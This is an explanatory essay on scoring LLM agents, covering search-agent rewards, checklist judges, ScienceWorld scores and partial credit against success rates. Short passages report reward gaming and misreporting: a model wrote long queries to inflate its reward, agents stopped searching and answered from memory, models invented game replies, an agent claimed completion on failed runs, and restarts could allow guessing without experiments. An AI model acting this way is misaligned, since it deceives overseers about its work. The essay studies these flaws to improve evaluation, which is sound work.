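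Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 37% of the HotpotQA questions correctly but completed only 3% of chores in households outside the training set. After training with the team's method, it reached 64% and 87%. An untrained model can remember or guess the answer to a question, but it can't put a clean bowl in a fridge by remembering where bowls usually go. A score of 37% in a search environment can therefore mean much less than the same score in a simulated house, even when both come from the same software.

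## Partial credit for search: answers, evidence and sub-questions

Most studies of search agents mark only the final answer, by comparing it with a key. The strictest comparison is exact match, which gives 1 if the two texts agree and 0 if they don't. A program usually tidies both texts first. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a method for training search agents, converts them to lower case, strips punctuation, drops articles and accepts any alias in the key. "The Beatles" therefore matches "beatles". But if the key lists only "Marie Curie" and the agent answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie", exact match gives 0 even though the answer is correct.

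Word-overlap F1 is more forgiving. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, with recall, the share of the key's words that appear in the answer:

$$P = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad R = \frac{2}{2} = 1, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = 0.8$$

*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes F1 as a common training reward for search agents, alongside a mark for correct formatting.

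F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit. "Pierre Curie" scores 0.5 when the reference answer is "Marie Curie". A correct answer in different words can also score 0. *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, includes a correct and more detailed answer that scored 0 on both exact match and F1.

F1 is a poor measure of whether a single answer is right. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that its correlation with human verdicts was 0.451 even at the most lenient cut-off, while the lowest correlation for a language model judge was 0.653. *CUS-QA* (2025) found that similar text-overlap measures had correlations above 0.85 with human judgments when comparing whole systems. Overlap scores may therefore be good enough for ranking agents but not for training, which uses the score of each individual run.

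Neither measure reflects progress. For the previous section's question about the birthplace of the singer behind the fragrance Curious, the key is "McComb, Mississippi". One agent finds out that the singer is Britney Spears but wrongly answers "Jackson, Mississippi". Another guesses the same answer without searching. Both get an F1 of 0.5 because "Mississippi" matches the key.

### Counting the passages an agent found

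One way to credit progress is passage recall, the share of the needed passages that the agent's searches returned at any point:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\text{passages retrieved} \cap \text{passages needed}|}{|\text{passages needed}|}$$

Han, Jung and colleagues (*Can David Beat Goliath?*, 2026) tested this as a training reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 5,276 HotpotQA questions, starting with four example runs by an expert agent. With a reward for answer correctness alone, the model answered an average of 16.5% of questions correctly across six multi-hop question sets. When the reward was half recall and half answer correctness, it answered 20.0% correctly. Restarting promising runs from their last useful search raised this to 22.0%.

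Recall counts a passage as soon as the retriever returns it, whether or not the agent uses it. The best model in that experiment retrieved all the needed passages for 31.6% of HotpotQA questions but correctly answered only 24.8% of all the questions. So for at least 6.8% of the questions, it had all the needed passages but answered incorrectly.

Recall also doesn't penalize wasted searches. Han and colleagues wanted this because an agent that is still missing evidence shouldn't lose marks for a failed search. The risk is that the agent searches endlessly, but this didn't happen on HotpotQA, where only 9.8% of the model's searches came after it had found all the evidence.

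A fixed list of needed passages has the same drawback as AgentBoard's fixed list of observations. The agent gets no credit for finding an unlisted page that states the fact just as clearly.

### Checking the sub-questions

A more demanding method splits the question into $K$ sub-questions with known answers and counts the ones the agent gets right:

$$\text{sub-question credit} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_k \text{ is correct}]$$

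The bracket is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The Curious question has two sub-questions, who launched the fragrance and where she was born. An agent that retrieves Spears's biography but misreads her birthplace gets full recall but only half the sub-question credit.

The table shows scores for five invented runs on this question. The last column uses the reward in *S³-R1* (2026), the average of exact match and passage recall.

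| Run | Exact match | F1 | Passage recall | Sub-questions | Average of exact match and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds both passages, answers "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds both passages, answers "Pike County, Mississippi" | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds only the fragrance passage, answers "Jackson, Mississippi" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Never searches, remembers "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
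| Never searches, guesses "Jackson, Mississippi" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 ranks the agent that found everything and named the county below the one that guessed. *S³-R1* averages the two scores so that an agent that searches well but answers wrongly doesn't get zero, as the second run shows. But an agent that never searched and happened to know the answer also averages 0.5. Understanding how an agent searches requires seeing the two scores separately.

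StepSearch, a 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues, trains agents using sub-questions that GPT-4o wrote for questions in MuSiQue, together with reference documents and search keywords. According to Han and colleagues, the reward scores each search by how closely the retrieved text resembles the annotated evidence. It doesn't check the agent's answers to the sub-questions.

Liang and colleagues list StepSearch's results next to those of Search-R1, which rewards only the final answer. With a base model of 3 billion parameters, StepSearch scored 0.181 on MuSiQue and Search-R1 scored 0.066, but the comparison isn't fair because only StepSearch was trained on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which neither was trained on, the scores were 0.339 and 0.274. With the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the scores on that set were closer, at 0.320 and 0.310. The methods also used different training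 algorithms, so it's hard to say how much the sub-questions contributed.

The benefit also seems to depend on the amount of training. When Han and colleagues gave every method the same small training budget, StepSearch averaged 7.8%, and a version of Search-R1 that rewards finding the document with the answer averaged 11.9%.

### Measuring what each search adds

The third approach doesn't need a list of passages or sub-questions, only the final answer. Liang and colleagues take the run up to a given search and work out how probable the model considers the correct answer. They then replace the search results with results from unrelated questions and work it out again. The difference is the information gain of search $t$:

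$$IG_t = \log p(a^* \mid \text{real results}) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(a^* \mid \text{random results}_j)$$

Here $a^*$ is the correct answer and $N$ is 3. The logarithms are averages per token (a word or a piece of one), so that long answers don't get lower scores just for being long.

In one example, the question asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. A search for the father of modern experimental psychology returns a passage on Wilhelm Wundt that also names his father, Maximilian. The two terms are −1.82 after the search and −3.54 before it, so the gain is 1.72. The probability of each token of the correct answer rises from about 3% to about 16%.

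The measure works badly on questions the model can already answer. A search for the capital of France scores only 0.13, because the model was already confident about Paris. A sensible search for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed scores −0.24. The retrieved passage says that construction ran from 1887 to 1889, and the extra year makes the model less sure of 1889 than unrelated passages do.

Liang and colleagues ignore any gain between −0.5 and 0.5 and scale the remaining negative gains to a tenth of their value. Without this scaling, the model learned to avoid searching. They also divide each reward by the length of the query, because the model had learned to increase its reward by writing very long queries.

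With these corrections, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.430 on exact match across seven question sets. The same training averaged 0.403 without the information-gain reward and 0.391 with negative gains at full strength.

Zhong and colleagues compare the model's confidence with and without the search result, and use the information gain to decide when to give the model a hint or start an extra run from a promising point. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 37.30%, compared with 32.37% for Search-R1. Without the branching based on information gain, it still scored 36.42%, so most of the lead came from other parts of the method.

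Scoring each search by its immediate gain can also credit the wrong search. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) considers two facts that help only in combination. Suppose that together they add 0.8. The first fact the agent finds earns 0 and the second earns 0.8, although the agent needed both. The proposed remedy is to measure at the end how much worse off the agent would be without each fact, which gives each one 0.8.

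In Liang and colleagues' results, the first search usually gained the most, even on multi-hop questions, with 0.91 against 0.68 for the second and 0.31 for the third. That may be because one search often turns up more than one fact, as it did with the Wundts. The problem could still arise on questions where the first fact is useless alone.

Information gain is better suited to training agents than to comparing them, because it depends on the probabilities the model assigned before the search. Two agents can send the same query, read the same passages and get different scores.

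*DeltaTTG* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress without looking at the evidence. It trains a separate model on recorded runs to predict how many tokens an agent still has to write before it succeeds. A step that reduces this estimate gets a larger share of the credit if the run did better than other attempts at the same task, and a smaller share of the blame if it did worse. The main difference from the other three measures is that a good search in a failed run still gets no positive credit. On questions about scientific papers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 67.79%, compared with 65.07% for ordinary GRPO.

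### Chains and comparisons

Search order matters in a chain question, such as the one about Curious, but not in a comparison question, such as which profession Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow share.

Suppose an agent remembers that Curious is a Britney Spears fragrance, so it searches for her birthplace first and then looks up the fragrance to check. On the comparison question, another agent looks up Barlow and then Jericho, although the question's author listed Jericho first. For each run, the table shows the share of needed facts found and two ordered scores from the pointer rule. The first ordered score treats facts found early as momentary events and discards them, while the second treats them as lasting states and keeps them.

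| Run | Any order | Ordered, early finds lost | Ordered, early finds kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: birthplace, then fragrance | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Comparison: Barlow, then Jericho | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chain: birthplace only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The lost half mark on the comparison question is unjustified. On the chain question, it at least indicates that the agent skipped ahead by knowing or guessing the link. But the agent went back and checked, so it ended up with the same evidence as one that followed the expected order. Keeping credit for evidence found early makes more sense for search, because a retrieved passage stays in the agent's context.

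In the third row, the agent has good evidence of where Spears was born but none that she is the right singer. The unordered score of 0.5 describes this accurately. The ordered score is 0, the same as for a run that found nothing.

Training rewards tend not to depend on the order in which an agent finds facts. Han and colleagues say that a run is useful only if it finds the linking fact and then the answer, yet their reward pools everything the agent retrieved. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also credits facts in any order. That seems reasonable, because an agent that doesn't know the linking fact, such as who the singer is, has to find it before the answer. An order rule would mainly affect agents that already know some of the facts.

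### The agent that already knows

Agents often answer correctly from memory, which earns full marks for the answer and none for the evidence. One model that Han and colleagues trained with a reward for the final answer stopped searching and still got 12.9% of HotpotQA questions right. Another, trained with a reward for retrieving the answer document, got 19.0% right but found all the needed passages for only 6.7% of questions, so at least 64% of its correct answers came from memory, guesswork or incomplete evidence.

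Han and colleagues call the loss of searching "retrieval collapse" and trace it to the reward. Early in training, most of a weak model's searches find nothing useful. If only the runs that answer from memory succeed, training reinforces answering from memory. More runs per update don't necessarily fix this. A published training log for ordinary GRPO with 3,072 runs per update, over twenty times as many as Han and colleagues used, ends with an average of 0.0 valid searches per run.

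The damage appears on questions that models can't answer from memory. One of the six question sets covers facts from after the models' training data ends. On that set, Han and colleagues' main version, trained on questions generated from Wikipedia's link structure, scored 36.9% and the next-best method scored 16.7%. On HotpotQA, where memory helps, the scores were 23.5% and 19.0%.

That is a good argument for rewarding evidence during training, but a weaker one for marking down a correct answer in a test. Someone who only wants to know where Britney Spears was born loses nothing if the agent answers correctly from memory, and the agent avoids two searches. Someone who has to cite a source, or who can't tell whether the agent remembered the fact or invented it, needs the evidence.

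The bonus in Zhong and colleagues' reward is a poor compromise. It adds 0.1 to the F1 score if the agent searched and got at least one word of the answer right, so an agent that already knows the answer can earn the bonus with a pointless query. More strangely, the reward can score an agent that found the correct answer below one that guessed. An agent gets 0.2 if the correct answer appears in its notes but its final answer shares no words with the key. On the Curious question, an agent that noted down "McComb, Mississippi" and then answered "Louisiana" would get 0.2, while one that searched, learned nothing and guessed "Jackson, Mississippi" would get 0.6.

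Information gain handles memory better, since a search for something the model already knows earns about zero. After training, Liang and colleagues' model made an average of 1.3 searches on single-hop questions and 2.4 on multi-hop ones. A comparison model trained without the information-gain reward searched almost as often on single-hop questions (2.0) as on multi-hop ones (2.3).

### AgentBoard's database questions

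AgentBoard has three sets of questions, on weather, films and computer science papers, that an agent answers by calling functions to query a database. To keep agents from answering from memory, Ma and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the agent consulted the databases. They also chose questions that the best models of the time couldn't answer directly, and gave each agent a worked example of how to query.

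Annotators identified the function calls needed to answer each question, and the output of each call became a subgoal. To get credit for a subgoal, an agent has to make the database return that output. AgentBoard scores these subgoals with the same progress rate it uses for its other tasks.

This design makes sense because the tasks are meant to test tool use, and an agent that answers from memory has not demonstrated it. The subgoals are also much more precise than the text patterns in AgentBoard's ScienceWorld tasks, where reading any temperature on any thermometer could earn credit. Ma and colleagues designed the functions so that no function can replace another, which leaves few alternative solutions for the annotators to miss.

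The progress rate also shows differences that the success rate does not. Llama2-70b and Llama3-8b completed none of these tasks but averaged 48.3% and 44.2% progress, so they evidently made some of the right calls without reaching an answer. GPT-4 completed 68.3% of the tasks and averaged 85.1% progress.

The drawback is that the rule can penalize an agent for what it already knows. For example, an agent asked for the birthplace of a film's director may already know who directed the film. It skips that lookup, as a person with the same knowledge would, then finds the director's record in the database and gives the right answer. It misses a subgoal even though it used the tool to find the fact it lacked.

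Choosing questions that models can't answer from memory avoids most of these cases. It's the better of the two safeguards because it removes the shortcut without penalizing any agent. But a film question that models couldn't answer in 2023 may be easy for a model in 2026, which leaves only the rule about consulting the databases. Questions about weather readings for particular places and dates should stay hard for longer, because few models will have memorized them.

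### Checklists that a language model marks

Luo and colleagues list the facts an agent should find and have a language model check whether it found them, because a scorer can't list every page on the open web that might contain a fact. In one example, the agent must name a journal from clues about a European tour, a film about a US president and an article with "polyphony" in its title. The checklist has seven claims, including that the Carpe Diem Tour ended in 2012, that the film *Lincoln* came out that year, and that Ken Walibora published in *Research in African Literatures*.

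The judge reads everything the agent retrieved and finds the earliest source that supports each claim. The search that returned that source earns 1/7, and finding the same fact again earns nothing. In training, Luo and colleagues combine this credit with the usual reward for the final answer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 5 points on five tests of web research, with the largest gain on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants (45.9% against 34.8%). Doubling the weight of the evidence credit lowered the GAIA score to 37.2%, so rewarding fact collection too heavily can make answers worse.

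The checklist score tracks success only loosely. Over eight runs on each of 320 training questions, the median correct run covered 42% of the claims and the median incorrect run 26%. If all the claims were necessary, a correct run should cover nearly all of them. But the checklist follows one route through the question, as AgentBoard's subgoals do, and agents take shortcuts. On the journal question, an agent could ignore the tour and the film, search for an article about polyphony in African literature and find the journal directly. It would get the right answer while covering only three of the seven claims, or 43%.

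A checklist is also only as good as its judge. The usual check is to compare the judge's marks with a person's and correct for agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa does this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) argues that kappa should be the main figure reported, because raw agreement of 80 to 85% on one set of judging tasks came with a kappa of only about 0.48. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement of about a third, but the formula would then give a kappa of 0.70 or more. At those levels of raw agreement, a kappa of 0.48 needs chance agreement above 60%. The advice is still sound, since raw agreement doesn't correct for chance.

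In *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, the model judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items, with a kappa of 0.793. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of people marking the accuracy of answers. The two studies used different questions, but a good model judge seems to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.

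Small error rates add up over a checklist. If a judge agrees with a person on 92.8% of items and its errors are independent, it agrees on all seven claims only $0.928^7 \approx 59\%$ of the time. Most of the remaining scores would be off by one claim, or 0.14, which is nearly as large as the gap between the median scores of correct and incorrect runs.

Chong and colleagues run the judge several times, take the majority verdict, and use the spread of its marks to identify items where the verdict is uncertain. This method detects inconsistent marking but not mistakes that the judge repeats on every run. For example, a judge might always accept a page that mentions both the Carpe Diem Tour and 2012 as proof that the tour ended that year. Deciding whether a web page supports a claim is also harder than marking an answer against a key, so *ListQA*'s 92.8% may be too optimistic for a checklist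 like Luo and colleagues'.

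## What the scores show about an agent's competence

Average scores on ScienceWorld rose from 17 out of 100 in 2022 to 96 in 2026. Agents have clearly improved, but the two numbers come from different tests. Neither shows how many experiments an agent can finish or whether it could do similar work outside the simulator.

### ScienceWorld from 2022 to 2026

The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested in 2022, DRRN, averaged 0.17 after training for 100,000 steps in each of eight copies of the simulator. The two 11-billion-parameter models averaged 0.08 after training on more than 200,000 examples from the oracle's solutions. An agent that picked valid commands at random averaged 0.03.

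By early 2025, language models that had not practised in the simulator were scoring far higher. In the first version of *TALES*, Cui and colleagues found average scores of 82.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80.1 for OpenAI's o1. In the current version, which covers experiments up to October 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 leads on ScienceWorld with 96.3, followed by GPT-5.4 with 95.2 and Claude Opus 5 with 95.0.

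| Agent | Year | Average score | Training in ScienceWorld | Valid-action list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2022 | 3 | None | Yes |
| Two exam-trained models, 11 billion parameters | 2022 | 8 | Worked solutions | Yes |
| DRRN, 1.5 million parameters | 2022 | 17 | Trial and error | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 82 | None | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 96 | None | No |

In an April 2026 article, Ai2 reported that scores rose from "below 10%" in 2022 to the "low 80s" in early 2025. The 2022 figure covers only models that had done well on school science exams, and those models averaged 0.08. It leaves out DRRN, the best agent of 2022 with a score of 0.17, because DRRN had never trained on exam questions. A comparison of each year's best agents should therefore start at 0.17. The "low 80s" figure was right for early 2025 but no longer describes the leading models.

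Even the score of 0.08 depended on a list of valid actions. When Wang and colleagues first let one of the two exam-trained models write its own commands, it scored zero because most of them were invalid or useless. They then had the model rank several candidate commands and ran the highest-ranked one that appeared on the list.

Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56.7 on ScienceWorld, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 87.0. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 30.5, less than half the 67.3 of Claude 3.5 Haiku. These lower scores probably don't mean that the newer models know less about basic science, such as how to melt ice.

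Cui and colleagues found one possible cause of low scores in Claude models released after Opus 4.6, which often kept writing after their first command, inventing the game's replies and treating them as real. On matched Jericho games, this cut the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 38.9 to 5.3. Cui and colleagues now have most of these models submit each command through a tool. They don't say whether the same habit explains the low scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but how a model submits commands can affect its score more than its knowledge of science does.

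Cui and colleagues ran the strongest models in their study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only on Jericho, so neither has a ScienceWorld score. Current models are still far from solving Jericho.

### Different tests with the same name

Cui and colleagues tested how hints affect the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on TextWorld, a set of cooking games. The model scored 18% with the short general instruction that *TALES* uses, 32% with the command templates that AgentBoard supplies, and 39% with a list of currently possible commands. The effect on ScienceWorld may be larger or smaller, but the difference on TextWorld is large enough to consider when interpreting scores.

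Some current studies give agents much more help than that. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), the agent plays ScienceWorld with every simplification switched on and a worked example in its prompt.

Step limits also vary. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) allows 30 steps and *LifeMem* (2026) allows 35, while Wang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both allow 100. The oracle's solutions average at least 70 actions for eleven of the thirty tasks, including all those on changes of state, ramps and genetics. An agent that copied the oracle would almost never finish these within 30 steps, unless aids such as teleporting shortened the route. However, more steps may not help much, since Cui and colleagues found only minimal gains outside Jericho when they raised the limit from 100 to 300 for seven models.

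A step limit can also change which of two agents looks better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on four other interactive benchmarks, giving each model eight tries per task and varying the number of turns. The trained models were clearly ahead with plenty of turns. With few turns, their lead shrank, and on some tasks the untrained model did better.

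An agent's score also depends on the choice of test tasks. ScienceWorld's official test set has 1,819 variations, and *World Potential Model* (2026) uses all of them. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses at most ten per task, 271 in all, so that tasks with many variations don't dominate. The cap is sensible because one friction task accounts for 1,386 of ScienceWorld's 7,207 variations. An agent that solved everything except that task would score 97% if each task counted equally, but 81% if each variation did.

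*TALES* has thirty ScienceWorld games, apparently one per task, and they seem fairly short. The walkthroughs average 42 steps and earn full marks on every game within 100 steps, whereas the oracle's solutions to the genetics tasks average at least 130 steps.

Studies differ in which score from an episode they count. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* and *TALES* use the highest score the agent reached, while *Principles that Guide, Actions that Inform* (2026) uses the score at the last step. These scores can differ widely because an agent can lose all the points it has earned. The last study trained a model on 22,962 examples from ScienceWorld runs, 4,882 of which came from runs that scored points but ended at zero.

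### Average scores and success rates

Reports of ScienceWorld results also mix average scores with success rates. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a model trained with the paper's method completed 54.9%, 53.5% and 50.4% of ScienceWorld tasks in three separate training runs. These success rates are not directly comparable with Claude Opus 4.7's average score of 96.3, which includes partial credit for unfinished tasks.

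A rough conversion is possible if you know how well the failed runs did. If $s$ is the success rate and $u$ is the average score of the failed runs, both between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{average score} = s + (1 - s)\,u \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\text{average score} - u}{1 - u}$$

On AgentBoard's version of ScienceWorld, GPT-4's failed runs scored about 0.56 out of 1 on average. If failed runs in *TALES* had the same average, an overall score of 82.3 out of 100 would correspond to a success rate of about 60%, and 96.3 to about 92%. AgentBoard uses a different scoring rule, so these are only estimates. Still, the best models of early 2025, which scored in the low 80s, were probably failing a substantial share of the experiments.

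### Marks that need no science

Random choice from the valid commands earned 0.63 on the non-living-thing task, 0.07 for growing a plant and 0.03 or less on each of the other 28 tasks. The same score can therefore mean very different things on different tasks. One way to adjust for this is to measure how far an agent gets from the random score towards full marks:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{1 - \text{random score}}$$

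In *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games*, the language model RoBERTa scored 67.9 points on the non-living-thing task. Corrected for chance, its score is only 0.13, although 67.9 points seems to be about two-thirds of the task. The best version of Swift scored 99.0 points, which corrects to 0.97. DRRN's 2022 score of 0.56 corrects to −0.19, which is worse than chance.

Random commands almost never solve a task with two answer boxes, because the agent also has to find the object and move it. But an agent that can do those things and then guesses will be right half the time. If it knows the answer in a share $k$ of its attempts and guesses in the rest, the share it gets right is

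$$p = k + \frac{1 - k}{2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2p - 1$$

An agent that picks the right box 80% of the time may therefore have known the answer only 60% of the time.

Ten of the thirty tasks offer two options: three on temperatures and melting points, two on conductivity, three on comparing ramps and two on genetics. If the scorer doesn't require the experiment, an agent that always guesses could complete half of these, which would add almost 17 percentage points to its success rate over all thirty tasks.

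The problem could be worse in *TALES*, where agents can restart a ScienceWorld game and the highest score in the episode counts. Restarts let agents recover from mistakes that make a task impossible to finish. But if a restart brings back the same puzzle, an agent could try one box, restart and try the other. Completing all ten tasks this way, without an experiment, would be worth up to 33 points. Cui and colleagues released 47,022 agent logs, so anyone can check how often this happens.

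High scores also partly reflect general skills. Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between how well models did at Simon Says, a game of repeating commands that involves no science, and how far they got in the harder environments. This is consistent with the trouble the 2022 agents had finding their way around the house.

Lorup also runs a scripted solver through the same simulated experiments as the models, to show the highest score one could expect. The solver succeeded in 97.8% of episodes at the core levels and 92.3% at the harder ones, while the best model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded in 58.3% and 34.3%. The harder levels are nearly as solvable as the core ones, so the drop in the model's score reflects its own limits.

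### Known and unknown substances

ScienceWorld's paired tasks should distinguish recalling an answer from finding it by experiment. The table shows the average score of the five trained agents from 2022 on each half of the four pairs.

| Pair | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Melting point | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Conductivity | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Friction | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Genetics | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The overall averages are 0.060 for the known versions and 0.062 for the unknown ones, so recall gave no advantage. The largest difference favored the unknown version, with DRRN scoring 0.07 on the known conductivity task and 0.20 on the unknown one. These results are very weak evidence about recall, because the agents rarely got far enough to use what they knew.

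With current models, the problem is that scores are too high. If a model averages 96 over all thirty tasks, there is little room for a difference between the two tasks in a pair. A comparison would be more useful for models in the middle of the range, and the data for it exist. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* lists success rates by task, including melting points of known substances and conductivity of unknown ones, and Cui and colleagues publish scores for every ScienceWorld task.

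Even when an agent gets full marks with both the fork and unknown substance B, counting its actions could help tell whether it tested the fork. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that already knows a fork conducts can skip the experiment and finish in fewer steps. An agent that takes about as many steps with the fork as with substance B is probably running the experiment both times.

The pairs also can't rule out, under any analysis, that an agent is recalling the procedure. Making up a substance only stops the agent from recalling the substance's properties. Every unknown substance goes into the same textbook circuit, and the program that solves the task has been public since 2022. Full marks on the unknown version show that an agent can carry out a known experiment and act on the result, but not that it can work out how to test something.

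Games that few people have written about offer a cleaner test of that second ability. Cui and colleagues describe a run of GPT-6 Astra in Break-In, a little-known text adventure where a cockerel guards a chicken coop. At step 177, the model connected a rooster's red comb with a red hat it had seen. It put the hat on at step 217, and the cockerel later let it into the coop. This is a single run, but there was probably no walkthrough to remember. But in the famous game Zork, the model wrote at the first step that it knew the classic walkthrough.

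### Does partial credit predict success?

An agent loses marks on average in proportion to how often it fails and how much each failure costs:

$$1 - \text{average score} = (1 - s)(1 - u)$$

An agent that completes fewer tasks can have a higher average score than one that completes more, if it keeps more points on the tasks it fails. Suppose two agents each attempt 30 ScienceWorld tasks. Agent A completes 24. In each of the other six, it earns 50 points, then focuses on the wrong object and drops to zero. Agent B completes 15 and runs out of steps in the other 15 with 72 points each. Agent A averages 80 points and Agent B averages 86.

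| | Success rate | Average final score | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80 | 90 |
| Agent B | 50% | 86 | 86 |

Agent B has higher final scores than Agent A, even though it completes far fewer tasks. If the study instead counts the highest score in each episode, Agent A scores higher, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

This kind of reversal also happens in practice. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. An agent gets full marks only if it meets every requirement, and it scores zero if it breaks a mandatory one. The table compares two of the models on the 25 tasks where the agent gets no further instructions from the user.

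| | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.513 | 0.438 |
| Attempts with full marks | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Tasks completed at least once in eight attempts | 76% | 68% |
| Tasks completed in all eight attempts | 0% | 24% |

Gemini's higher average comes from near misses. It got partial credit in 28 of its 200 attempts, and those attempts averaged about 0.91, while Opus got partial credit in only four. Whether 0.91 is nearly as good as 1 depends on what the agent got wrong, which in a bank could be paying the wrong person.

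With only 25 tasks, both averages are very uncertain, and the two models could swap places on another set of tasks. The four models give twelve pairwise comparisons, six in each half of the benchmark. The average score and the rate of full marks agree on the order in nine of these, disagree in two and tie in one. So partial credit is a reasonable guide to which model completes more tasks, but it is unreliable when two models are close.

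It is a much worse guide to *how many* tasks a model completes. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tests agents on 97 scientific workflows with several stages, where the files that the agent produces have to agree with each other. Average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9, but agents fully passed only 3.1% to 20.6% of the workflows. The agent with the highest average, GPT-5.6 Sol, also shared the highest pass rate. If a full pass is worth 100, its failed attempts must have averaged

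$$\frac{87.9 - 20.6}{100 - 20.6} \approx 85\%$$

You'd expect numbers like these if a task has many parts and an agent makes occasional mistakes. If a workflow has twelve parts and an agent gets each right 88% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all twelve right only $0.88^{12} \approx 22\%$ of the time. An average score of 88 therefore doesn't mean the agent is 88% of the way to being able to do the work.

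For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewers went through GPT-5.5's failures on 165 tasks on working websites and checked its progress after every step. In 40 failed runs that reached the action limit, the agent had completed an average of 56.2% of the subgoals at its best point. Eight of these runs reached 80% or more, and none reached 100%.

Early progress was also the easiest to make. By the agent's own estimates, its first two actions brought it 23.6 and 19.0 points closer to finishing, and the sixth only 4.2. These estimates aren't reliable, since the agent reported 100% completion in seven of its 102 failed runs. But an agent that opens the right page and does nothing else could plausibly get a respectable partial score. Raising the action limit from 15 to 25 didn't help the one version of the agent tested this way, whose corrected success went from 35.15% to 34.55%.

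The audit also found errors in the success rates. In each of four settings, reviewers found that the automatic scorer had rejected 9 to 14 successful runs, which lowered the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Typical causes were correct answers in the wrong format and completed changes that the final check missed. If a run's partial-credit and success scores conflict, the success score may be wrong.

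Zhu and colleagues found that even the quality of individual steps can fall as success rises. They trained a model to solve programming problems over several turns, rewarding only the result of the whole run. During training, that reward rose by 0.331 while average step quality fell by 0.097, so the model would have seemed to be getting worse if only its steps had been scored.

### Repeated attempts

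Rupawalla's last row, the share of tasks completed in all eight attempts, is an example of a measure called pass^k. It estimates how often an agent would succeed $k$ times in a row. If an agent completes a task in $c$ of eight attempts, then for that task

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{8}{k}$$

which is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded. An agent that succeeds six times out of eight gets 0.75 for $k = 1$, 15/28 = 0.54 for $k = 2$, 15/70 = 0.21 for $k = 4$ and 0 for $k = 8$. The similarly named pass@k asks only whether at least one of $k$ attempts succeeded, so it rises as $k$ grows.

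Gemini is ahead on pass@k, which matters when someone can check the results and keep the best one. Opus is far ahead on pass^k, which matters when someone has to rely on every result. Gemini also has the higher average score here, so the average is a poor guide to reliability.

A model's total can be steady even when its results on individual tasks vary. In *Unsatz*, DeepSeek solved 18, 18 and 16 of the 80 simulated worlds in three rounds, but a repeat run gave a different outcome on 12% of them. A few repeats are therefore enough to compare models overall, but it takes many more to tell whether a model can do a particular experiment.

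### From a simulated house to a laboratory

In the Ai2 article, Peter Jansen, who led the development of ScienceWorld and DiscoveryWorld, argues for testing agents in simulation by asking what hope an agent has of curing cancer if it fails basic science. On this view, success in elementary experiments is a minimum requirement, and it is cheap to test.

These scores can show that an agent isn't ready to do research, but not that it is. In 2022, an agent that couldn't melt ice was clearly not ready for a laboratory. In 2026, an agent that scores 96 has met the minimum, which tells us little about whether it can do research. DiscoveryWorld's tasks are more demanding, but it's also a simulation, and no one has published results for the strongest current models on its full set of tasks.

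There is some evidence that skills learned in text carry over to richer environments. Wang and colleagues cite work on a household simulator with both text and 3D versions, where practice in the text version helped agents in the 3D one. However, this transfer was between two simulations and involved only household chores.

The main objection is that a text simulation leaves out much of what makes laboratory work hard. In ScienceWorld, an agent pours a liquid with one command and never spills it. Wang and colleagues warn against using agents trained there to give real-world advice.

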